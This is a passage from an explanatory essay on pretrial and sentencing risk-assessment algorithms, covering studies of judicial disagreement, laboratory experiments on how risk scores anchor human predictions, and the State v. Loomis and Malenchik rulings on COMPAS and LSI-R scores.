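When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. The models predicted that two of the magistrates would disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A defendant's chances depended on a rule that no lawyer could look up or challenge. The study did not compare the magistrates' decisions with what defendants did after release, so it can't show which magistrate was right about young defendants.

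The cases that fitted no rule suggest the opposite. They made up 2% to 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate, and the researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them. Every case in the sample involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county that the database lacked, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned. A formula using the same database would have missed all of these.

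### Should the recommendation bind?

The case for letting an algorithm decide who goes free before trial draws heavily on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine learning model on past New York City cases and simulated letting it choose whom to jail. In the simulations, the model could reduce missed hearings by up to about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed hearings. Manchanda and colleagues note that racial disparities also fell. No court had used the model, so these figures were forecasts of what automation might achieve.

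Ashesh Rambachan later applied a more demanding test to New York City data in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. A judge who jails many low-risk people may dislike taking chances, or may know something that isn't in the data. Rambachan tested whether any consistent set of preferences, combined with such private knowledge, could explain each judge's decisions. He estimated that none could for at least a fifth of the judges. This figure is a minimum because the test counts judges as mistaken only when no such explanation fits, so it does not conflict with Angelova and colleagues' 90%.

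Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions in their city would prevent about 300 offenses a year at the judges' existing release rates, saving society about $2.8 million. They also calculate that the city could release about 1,950 more people a year without raising the misconduct rate, which would be worth about $58 million in earnings and benefits. The $58 million is a weaker argument for a binding score than it appears, because it comes from releasing everyone, which requires no score. The number of incidents would also rise even though the rate fell: 15.9% of 83 people is about 13, while 14.7% of 100 people is about 15.

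The most obvious objection to a binding rule is that it would stop judges who do better than the tool from overriding it. On the average figures alone, the city would still gain, because the weaker judges are more numerous and make larger errors. Some of what the stronger judges know could also be built into the tool, as Angelova and colleagues propose, or taught to other judges. A rule could bind judges on release and still let them choose treatment or supervision. But even with a better tool, someone would have to notice that a record belonged to the wrong person or that a charge in the next county was missing.

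A second objection is that rearrest is a poor outcome to predict because arrests partly reflect biased policing. Pennsylvania switched to predicting reconviction for this reason. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that tools perpetuate racism because they are trained on biased data, and that they label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high. Goh and colleagues observe that the tools shown to disadvantage Black and Hispanic people all predict rearrest, whereas New York's predicts court attendance.

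This objection does not explain the judges' poor results in Angelova and colleagues' study, since they also did worse than the tool when only missed hearings counted. But it does matter for a binding rule. In that city the new-arrest score alone triggered a recommendation to detain, so a binding version would have jailed people solely on a prediction of rearrest. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, about 70% of the high-scoring people whom judges released anyway neither missed a hearing nor were arrested again. Whether a 30% chance of a missed hearing or an arrest justifies jail is a policy choice.

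A legislature could also limit overrides without abolishing them, for example by reserving them for judges with good records, as the study's results might suggest. But describing groups of judges took three and a half years of data, and the estimates for individual judges were still too noisy to rely on. Defendants could also reasonably complain if their judge's ranking determined whether anyone could consider their circumstances.

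A simpler limit on overrides would let judges release people against the tool's advice but not detain them against it, much as Kentucky's automatic release program could require release but not detention. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, this would have freed the 10 defendants in every 100 whom judges detained despite a recommendation to release. If those ten had behaved like others with that recommendation, one or two would have missed court or been arrested. The risk is that one of them had made a threat that wasn't in the tool's data.

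To guard against that, the law could let judges detain against the recommendation only for a short list of reasons, such as a threat to a witness or an error in the record. The list would exclude reasons such as a missing telephone number. No study here has tested such a rule, and its success would depend on whether judges respected the list or learned to describe every case to fit it, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did to get around their limit on overrides.

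These arguments are about bail. Angelova and colleagues point out that their method does not suit sentencing, where judges may lawfully have goals other than preventing misconduct, as Virginia's judges seem to have had with young defendants.

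## Laboratory experiments: does optional advice still pull the decision?

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can alter a risk score, choose when participants see it and pay them to follow it, while keeping the rest of the case the same. No court would deliberately give judges false scores to see how they respond. Maryland's worksheet mistakes accidentally created a similar test, but they changed a recommended sentence rather than a prediction.

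Most of these experiments use members of the public instead of judges. Participants read short descriptions of real defendants and predict whether each one got into trouble again. The researchers know what each defendant went on to do, so they can score the predictions. Unlike judges, participants don't decide whether anyone goes to jail, and they hear nothing from lawyers, police or the defendant's family.

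### How far a score moves a prediction

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit a crime within two years. Participants answered yes or no, then saw a computer program's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them the program was right 68% of the time, close to the accuracy of COMPAS.

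Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%), switching to the program's answer in 340 cases and away from it in 50. Agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%, the same 5.6-point increase that the PSA printout produced in Dane County. The exact match is partly luck, since the judge was choosing a type of bond and the participants were predicting crimes. But in both cases, optional advice removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Participants' accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, and they would have done better by copying the program every time.

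Harsh advice was at least as persuasive as lenient advice when measured by the share of disagreements it resolved. When the program predicted a crime, its advice cut the number of participants' predictions that disagreed with it from 309 to 229, or 26%. When it predicted no crime, disagreements fell from 1,149 to 939, or 18%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that lenient advice had more effect, because participants changed 260 predictions toward no crime and only 130 toward a crime. But participants had started out harsher than the program, so lenient advice had far more disagreements to resolve.

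A yes-or-no answer also hides smaller movements. Someone who raises an estimate of the risk from 20% to 40% after seeing a score will probably still answer no. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, avoided this problem by asking 554 online participants for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each participant assessed 25 defendants. One group saw only a description of the defendant, while the other also saw a risk tool's prediction. The researchers measured the tool's influence on predictions about each defendant as

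influence = (average with the score − average without it) ÷ (score − average without it)

Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the tool predicts 50%, and people who see the score estimate 42%. The score moved the estimate 12 of the 20 points toward the tool's prediction, so its influence is 0.6. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they copied it. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment, although they were free to ignore it.

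Their predictions improved but remained worse than the tool's. Green and Chen gave each prediction a mark of

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a missed hearing or a new arrest and 0 for neither. A prediction of 30% for someone who stayed out of trouble earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The average mark was 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, compared with 0.807 for the tool. Only about a quarter of the people who saw the score did better than the tool.

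Because the tool was usually the better predictor, it was sensible to give it a lot of weight. To test whether people also follow wrong scores, other researchers altered real COMPAS scores. Two groups rated the same 40 defendants. One group saw each score lowered by 3 points and the other saw it raised by 3, within the limits of the 0 to 10 scale. The first group's own ratings averaged 3.88 and the second group's averaged 5.96, which looks like anchoring. The displayed scores were never more than 6 points apart, so the ratings moved on average by at least a third of a point for each point of difference.

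In an earlier experiment with 225 people, the same researchers found that showing the true scores did not clearly change accuracy, which was 54% without them and 51% with them. Adding a warning like the one *Loomis* requires made no clear difference either. The two experiments' results are compatible, because a score can change many predictions without changing overall accuracy if it corrects some and makes others wrong.

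Legal training does not seem to prevent anchoring. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, legal professionals rolled a pair of dice that the researchers had rigged, then sentenced an imaginary shoplifter. Sentences averaged five months after a low roll and eight months after a high one.

### Seeing the score before or after forming a view

In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas in Green and Chen's they saw the score next to the description. This may be another reason why the advice seemed to have so much less influence in the first experiment.

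In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested the order directly. They randomly assigned 1,156 people to six conditions and asked each to assess 40 defendants. The table gives the average marks for four of the conditions and for the tool.

| What participants saw | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0.750 |
| Description and score together | 0.774 |
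| Description, then the score after making a prediction | 0.782 |
| Description and score together, then the true outcome | 0.751 |
| *Tool alone* | 0.803 |

Seeing the score alongside the description closed a little under half of the gap between unaided people and the tool, while making a prediction before seeing the score closed about 60% of it. The difference is small, but predicting first also worked best in a parallel experiment in which 732 people predicted whether borrowers would repay loans.

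About two-thirds of the total improvement appeared before participants had seen the score for the current case. Their first predictions earned an average of 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw any scores. These first predictions also improved during the session, so participants were probably learning from earlier scores how much weight to give a criminal record or a missed hearing. The Dane County judge may have learned from the printouts in the same way, in which case the trial understates the PSA's influence.

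Telling participants what each defendant had done made them worse at using the score. After the first case, many started to answer 0% or 100%, as if they had to guess the outcome instead of estimating a probability. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also gave participants feedback and found no effect. Neither result suggests that judges would learn to use a tool well just by hearing how their cases turned out.

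In a 2024 paper, *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo and colleagues studied how incorrect advice affects people's judgments. Participants judged a series of defendants and received advice from what they believed was an AI system, either before or after giving their own judgment. Incorrect advice made them less accurate, especially when it came first.

Every participant in these experiments could reject the advice, so differences in that right can't explain why the order mattered. A law that protects a judge's freedom to disagree but lets the score appear at the top of the file may therefore protect less independence than it seems to. A court could ask judges to write down a provisional decision before they open the score. This would take time in hearings that last five minutes, and some judges would open the score first anyway. Writing down a decision may also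 make judges slower to change it when the score reveals a mistake.

### How often the score appears

Advice that helps on average can still make good judgments worse. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalyzed data from Green and Chen's second experiment for people who made a prediction before seeing the tool's. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was better than the tool's. Seeing the tool's prediction made about a third of these worse, or about one in nine of all predictions.

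Noti and Chen then ran their own experiment with 1,096 people, who each assessed 50 defendants and always made their own prediction before they could see the tool's score. For some participants, a second program used the case, the tool's prediction and the participant's first answer to decide when to show the score.

| When the score appeared | Scores that participants accepted | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
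| Never | – | 0.719 |
| In every case | 31% | 0.770 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 68% | 0.755 |
| When the program expected it to help | 74% | 0.781 |

Participants accepted the score more than twice as often when it appeared only in some cases as when it appeared in all of them. This was true even when the cases with a score were chosen at random. Participants may have paid less attention to a score that was always there, or they may have taken an occasional score as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

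In their criticism of the Dane County trial, Raji and Liu suggest that a judge who sees more printouts may become more willing to follow them, but Noti and Chen's participants became less willing as they saw more. If judges behave the same way, the trial overstates the effect of showing the PSA in every case. An online session with 50 cases can't show how a judge would respond over several years, but the result makes the direction of the trial's error harder to guess.

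The selective program also fits McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to give recommendations less often. Participants performed slightly better with it than when they saw the score every time, but the mix of mistakes changed. The share of safe defendants whom they rated as risky fell from 38% to 23%, while the share of risky defendants whom they rated as safe rose from 42% to 51%. A court that adopted such a program would shift its errors toward leniency, even if it did not intend to.

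### Race and poverty

In *Disparate Interactions*, participants responded differently to the same tool depending on the defendant's race. When the score was lower than the estimates of people who had not seen it, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score 30% of the time for Black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

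Some of this came from double counting. The tool had already used each defendant's past arrests, convictions and missed hearings, but participants raised their risk estimates further because of them. Black defendants had longer records on average, so this raised their predicted risk more. New York's judges seem to have made the same mistake when they gave extra weight to old warrants and convictions. The difference in how far participants raised their estimates was small, at 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and chance could explain it in one of Green and Chen's two tests.

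In Green and Chen's second experiment, the racial gap was larger when the score appeared next to the description, where scores higher than the unaided estimates had an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The gap was 0.07 among participants who made a prediction before seeing the score. However, Green and Chen measured influence in this group against each participant's own first prediction, which leaves out any bias already in that prediction. The score therefore added less bias when it came second, but the final predictions may still have been biased.

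An experiment with real judges found an even larger difference by wealth. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a drug offender and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which summarizes the study, the researchers varied only the defendant's job and education and whether the file contained a risk assessment. The defendant was either a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Each judge saw one of the four versions. The table gives the estimated probability that a judge would choose jail or prison.

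| | Without the risk assessment | With the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Wealthier defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same risk assessment made the judges harsher toward the poorer defendant and more lenient toward the wealthier one. Averaged over the two defendants, the chance of incarceration stayed at about 53%, so comparing only the overall rates would have missed both effects.

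Skeem and her colleagues think the judges first saw poverty as a partial excuse, because the construction worker had faced disadvantages that the technician had not. Once a risk assessment turned the judges' attention to future crime, the same poverty looked like a reason to expect more of it. Virginia's judges seem to have viewed youth in a similar way, as both a partial excuse and a sign of risk.

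Only about 85 judges saw each version, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on each 15-point change is about 15 points. The evidence for a contrast between the two changes is much stronger. The researchers had tentatively expected no such contrast, which makes it more important to repeat the experiment. They also chose a case on the border between probation and prison, with a defendant at moderate to high risk, and they warn that wealth would probably matter less in a real courtroom, where judges have more information.

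### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

If judges trusted machines less than people, they would give a risk score less weight than the same advice from a colleague. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* with 1,019 people who had worked in policing or law. About four in ten were lawyers or law students, but fewer than 3% were judges.

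In the first of three experiments, participants estimated how likely each of eight defendants was to commit another felony. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. Some participants believed this estimate came from an algorithm, some from an experienced judge, and some from a survey of people like themselves, but the number was the same regardless of the supposed source.

Most participants (79%) gave the advice less weight than their own view. Participants gave an algorithm's advice 6% more weight than a judge's, and a judge's advice about 12% more than the survey's. By a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the algorithm and the judge were about equally persuasive. In another of the experiments, on sentence lengths, participants again gave an algorithm and a judge similar weight but relied more on prosecutors and experienced probation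 officers.

Participants' comments about algorithms did not reliably show how they used them. One participant changed their estimates to match the algorithm's completely, then commented that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors." Others praised the algorithm but gave it little or no weight. Kennedy and colleagues had too few judges to analyze separately, so it is unclear whether judges resemble the lawyers and police officers in the sample.

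### Making refusal more costly

None of these experiments randomly assigned judges to a rule that made a prediction optional, presumptive or binding. A few come closer by making the advice harder or less attractive to reject.

In another experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether money would make participants more responsive to the program. Paying them to agree with it did, but paying them for correct predictions or fining them more heavily for one kind of mistake did not. Two groups earned 10 pence whenever their answer matched the program's, whether or not it was right. When participants departed from the advice, those in the first group earned 50 pence if they were correct and lost 20 pence if they were wrong, while those in the second group earned 20 pence or lost 50.

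Let q be the probability that a departure is correct. Departing pays better than agreeing if

first group: 50q − 20(1 − q) > 10, so q must be above 43%

second group: 20q − 50(1 − q) > 10, so q must be above 86%

Participants changed about 14% of their predictions in the first group and 16% in the second, compared with 7.6% when no money was involved. A participant who cared only about money should have departed from the advice much less often in the second group than in the first. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference. But participants may have responded less to the amounts of money than to the message that the researchers wanted them to agree. P3, the judge who felt bound to follow the PSA during a pilot program, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion from a remark in training.

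Green and Chen tried a milder form of pressure by filling in the tool's prediction on the answer form. Participants could select a different number with one click. Their marks did not differ clearly from those of people who saw the prediction and filled in the form themselves. Green and Chen compare this to courts that make the score a presumptive default, but a judge in such a court may have to explain a departure and face criticism for it, while participants only had to click.

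The experiment closest to a binding rule was about forecasting students' scores on a standardized test. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that participants knew was imperfect. Some participants had to accept all the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, and only about a third of them chose it. When participants could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, about three-quarters chose the model. In a further experiment, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2 points.

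This suggests that judges might accept a fairly strict rule as long as it left them a little freedom. But the participants chose whether the model would bind them, and a legislature would not give judges that choice. A small adjustment also suits sentence lengths better than bail, where there may be no option between release and jail. And willingness to use a model does not show whether a judge would make better decisions under a rule that left no choice.

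Evidence from a real workplace suggests that a moderate obstacle need not stop people from correcting an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff on a child welfare hotline who decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike most laboratory participants, they had other information that could reveal the mistake.

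### Why strong anchoring can coexist with small effects in court

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to frequent overrides and the modest effects of risk tools on decisions in real courts. In the laboratory, scores shifted estimates substantially. Both can be true, partly because a judge has to turn an estimate into a decision. Suppose a judge detains anyone whose risk seems to be above 50%, and puts the risks of ten defendants at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If a tool then raises every estimate by 10 points, capped at 100%, the decision changes only for the defendant at 45%.

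Judges also know more about a case than participants in an experiment do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge may notice a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, while experiments simplify the information available in court. When participants have only a few facts, a score is bound to be a large part of what they know.

A field experiment in college admissions supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. On average, a more favorable score did not meaningfully change an applicant's chances, even when the two scores were far apart. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university had introduced the scores mainly to help them decide where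 to focus.

But additional information doesn't always protect people from bad advice. Maryland's judges also knew a good deal about their cases and still followed mistaken recommendations in drug and violent cases. The worksheet gave them a sentence they could adopt directly, whereas the admissions officers had to work out what to do with a score. This may be why the judges were easier to sway.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research which found that people are less prone to automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions, but that complex tasks and time pressure can make them rely too much on a machine. An elected bail judge with five minutes for each hearing is both accountable to voters and short of time, so laboratory results could overstate or understate how much algorithmic advice influences the judge.

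Anchoring also differs from automation bias. The people who saw altered COMPAS scores had no information that clearly contradicted the scores, so giving them some weight was reasonable. Much of the error still carried over into their ratings. The modest average effects in real courts offer little reassurance about such errors. Court staff presumably calculate most scores correctly, so we can learn almost nothing from the averages about the occasional case in which a score is based on another person's criminal record.

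In that case, the right to reject the score helps the defendant only if the judge notices that something is wrong. Green and Chen's participants were bad at this. In both experiments, they did not rate the tool as more accurate when its predictions were better, and in the first experiment the more confident participants made worse predictions. They knew only a defendant's age, race, sex, charge and record. A judge has a better chance of finding the mistake if the defense lawyer has seen the score and the facts behind it and had time to check them before the hearing.

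## State v. Loomis: a court allows the score if it does not decide the sentence

Eric Loomis's lawyer could check the facts behind his client's COMPAS risk score but not the formula, because the company that makes COMPAS treats the formula as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge could still consider such a score at sentencing, as long as it did not decide the sentence. Unlike laws in Kentucky and Pennsylvania that require judges to give a tool at least some attention, the ruling limits how much weight they may give it.

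### A high score and six years in prison

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offenses. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterward. In a plea bargain, he admitted two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", so the judge could consider them at sentencing. The maximum sentence for the two offenses he admitted was 17 years and 6 months.

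The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how harsh the sentence should be. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in determining the right sentence.

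Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He also believed the prosecution's account of the shooting and counted it against Loomis. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

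Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not meant for decisions about incarceration and that the judge could not know whether it had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused the request. He said he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

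### Secrecy, group data and gender

Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, in three ways.

Loomis objected that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information but could not test the accuracy of a secret formula. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct a wrong answer, or argue that other facts made the score misleading. This answered only part of his objection, because he could not show that the formula gave his arrests too much weight. The court also had no local evidence that COMPAS was accurate, because Wisconsin had not tested it on its own population. A New York study had found it satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound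 evidence that it predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that its general scale met a conventional standard of accuracy and its violence scale did not.

Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence, because it describes how people with similar answers have behaved. The state's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and had failed under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offense. The court agreed that letting such a score determine a sentence would raise a due process problem, but it considered the judge's discretion the solution. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to depart from them in the same way.

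His last objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared men only with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. It did not decide whether the tool violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not argued that it did. The US Supreme Court had once used that guarantee to strike down an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for men than for women to buy weak beer.

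### What a judge may do with the score

The court divided the uses of COMPAS at sentencing as follows.

| The score may help a judge to | The score may not |
|---|---|
| Find low-risk defendants who can avoid prison | Determine whether someone goes to prison |
| Assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision | Be the determinative factor in that assessment |
| Set the conditions of probation or supervision | Determine how severe the sentence is |

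The top row is hard to apply because deciding who can avoid prison also means deciding who goes there. The two rules are consistent if judges may consider the score in that decision without letting it determine the outcome, or if they may use it only to keep people out of prison. The court did not adopt the second reading, since it upheld a sentence in which the judge had cited the score as a reason against probation.

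A judge who considers the score must explain which other factors "independently support the sentence". Every presentence report that includes COMPAS must also list the limits on its use and give five written cautions:

- The company has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
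- The tool compares defendants with a national sample. Nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The company developed it for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that Horne had known the tool's main limits from the report and had given the score "little or no weight". Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, although the lawyers at the hearing could answer few questions about how the tool worked.

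Under *Loomis*, judges may choose whether to use COMPAS, and may accept some parts of the assessment and reject others. A Wisconsin law that sent everyone with a high score to prison would probably violate due process. Even a law that made prison the default for high scores would be doubtful, because the score would then decide every case in which the judge found no reason to depart from the default.

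### Indiana's earlier ruling

The Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar result six years earlier, with more enthusiasm for the scores, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, who was 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, a questionnaire about criminal record, work, family, friends and attitudes, which put him in the high-risk category. A second questionnaire indicated that he probably had a substance dependence disorder. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

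The Indiana court held that a score is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, meaning a fact that justifies a harsher or lighter sentence, and that it must not determine the sentence's overall length. One reason was that the probation officer who fills in the LSI-R has to judge, for example, how much a defendant's attitudes need to improve, and the sentencing judge may see the same person differently. Judges may still consider a score in decisions about suspending part of the sentence, ordering treatment or setting the terms of probation.

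The rule applies to low scores too. On the same day, the court applied the rule from *Malenchik* in the appeal of a man convicted of child molesting, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010). He had complained that the trial judge did not count his relatively low LSI-R score in his favor.

The Indiana Supreme Court gave judges more encouragement to use the scores than Wisconsin's did, and fewer cautions. It said that judges should consider the scores "if possible", found the tools reliable enough for sentencing and required no written warnings. It also disapproved an earlier ruling by the state's appeals court that judges abuse their discretion when they rely on scoring models to determine a sentence.

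Malenchik's LSI-R score took into account his criminal history, which the judge had already held against him. The court did not object, because evidence at sentencing often overlaps. But a score based largely on a defendant's record can't independently confirm what the record suggests. Suppose a judge reads a man's record and puts his risk at 50%, and a tool that uses the same record also gives 50%. The judge has learned little and should stay near 50%, but may go up to 70% if he treats the score as a separate warning. The same problem arises in *Loomis*, where Horne said that COMPAS had "reinforced" factors such as Loomis's history, although COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history.

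### How could an appeal court tell?

Both courts treated the judge's freedom to depart from the score as the safeguard, and both checked for that freedom by looking for other reasons in the judge's explanation. Whether that check works depends on what "determinative" means. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, says the score must not be the "exclusive determining factor". On that reading, a judge breaks the rule only by citing no other reason, which hardly any judge would do.

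A more demanding test is whether the sentence would have been different without the score. Suppose a judge imposes prison when the reasons for it add up to more than 10 points. A defendant gets 5 points for the crime, 4 for his record and 2 for a high risk score, 11 in total. The score contributed less than a fifth of the total, but without it he would have had 9 points and avoided prison. The judge can truthfully name the crime and the record as reasons, and an appeal court would find them adequate.

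A judge can meet the requirement of independent support even when the score changed the sentence, because the same facts can support a wide range of sentences. Loomis faced up to 17 and a half years in prison, and his crimes and record could presumably have justified four years as well as six. If the score had moved the judge from four to six, every other reason he gave would still have supported six.

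The defendant also has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the judge relied on an improper factor. The best evidence is usually what the judge said at sentencing, and Horne had cited the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave more weight to his later assurance that the score had made no difference. Horne may well have been right. Loomis had a long record, Horne thought Loomis had taken part in a shooting, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. But Horne gave that assurance after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and judges can misdescribe their reasoning, as some in Yacoby and colleagues' think-aloud study seem to have done.

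Maryland's worksheet mistakes changed sentences, yet an appeal court reading any one of the files would probably have found a crime and a record that justified the result. The mistakes' influence was visible only across many cases, so an appeal, which concerns a single case, can miss it. The *Loomis* rule may even make a score's influence harder to see, because a judge risks reversal by admitting that the score was decisive but not by mentioning it in passing. Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the laboratory experiments on risk scores, objects more broadly to relying on human oversight as a safeguard.

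Appeal courts have the same difficulty with other improper influences, such as a defendant's gender, and they usually have to trust the judge's explanation. The influence of a risk score could be easier to check, because a court controls when the judge sees the score. If judges had to record a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS page, an appeal court could compare that sentence with the final one. Abrahamson's proposal would produce a fuller explanation, but not a record of what the judge would have done without the score.

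### Testing the warnings

The court expected its cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves, but critics doubted this from the start. According to EPIC's summary, the law professor Danielle Citron called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted" because people tend to rely on automated decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that judges have limited ability to evaluate risk tools and that anchoring pulls them toward a score once they have seen it.

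Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans who had served on juries to estimate each defendant's risk in a set of 50 real past cases and decide whether to grant bail. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

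The researchers then tried to make the warnings more effective. They rewrote them in plain language, added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate, showed participants the prediction before they had made their own decision, and used more cases of violent crime. None of this changed the result. Giving participants feedback and paying them for correct answers had a small effect that could have been due to chance. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payments, participants became less likely to follow the advice, but the drop was larger when the advice was closer to the truth.

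The wording of the cautions may explain some of this. A judge who reads that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin still doesn't know whether an 8 should be a 6 or a 10. Every report contains the same cautions, so a judge can't use them to tell a reliable score from an unreliable one. A judge who takes them seriously can only trust all scores less, including the correct ones.

The participants were not judges, and they decided on bail instead of sentences. The second difference could matter because a small drop in estimated risk may be enough to take a few months off a sentence but not to turn a refusal of bail into a release. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect on sentence length, but it doesn't support the court's assumption that informed readers will discount a score when they should.

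### The choice inside "high risk"

The five cautions do not include the rate at which people with high scores reoffend. In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) argue that this omission conceals a value judgment. COMPAS ranks each defendant against a comparison group and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe's manual leaves users to decide how much risk is too much. But a judge who relies on the labels without question also accepts a particular balance between needless detentions and new crimes.

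They measured that balance using records from Broward County, Florida, which show who committed a new crime within two years. The table shows the errors a judge would have made in a random sample of 1,440 defendants by jailing everyone at or above a given score.

| Judge jails everyone who scores | Jailed but did not reoffend | Released and reoffended | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 650 |
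| 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 514 |

At the lower cut-off, a judge would have jailed nearly eight people needlessly for every reoffender released. A cut-off of 9 produced the fewest total errors. Engel and colleagues conclude that COMPAS favors jail over release and that judges don't know it. They describe 4 and 7 as the medium-risk and high-risk cut-offs, but the labels begin at 5 and 8, so the table somewhat overstates how harsh it would be to follow the labels.

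It is less clear that this amounts to a bias. Counting total errors treats one needless detention as being as bad as one new crime, which Engel and colleagues acknowledge is also a value judgment. By that measure, releasing all 1,440 defendants, 514 of whom reoffended, would have been as good as jailing those who scored 7 or more. Their corrected model, which aimed for the fewest total errors, got about two-thirds of cases right but would have released about 61% of the people who went on to reoffend. Many legislatures would reject that trade-off. The better-supported conclusion is that someone accountable to the public should choose the cut-off and that judges should know what it implies.

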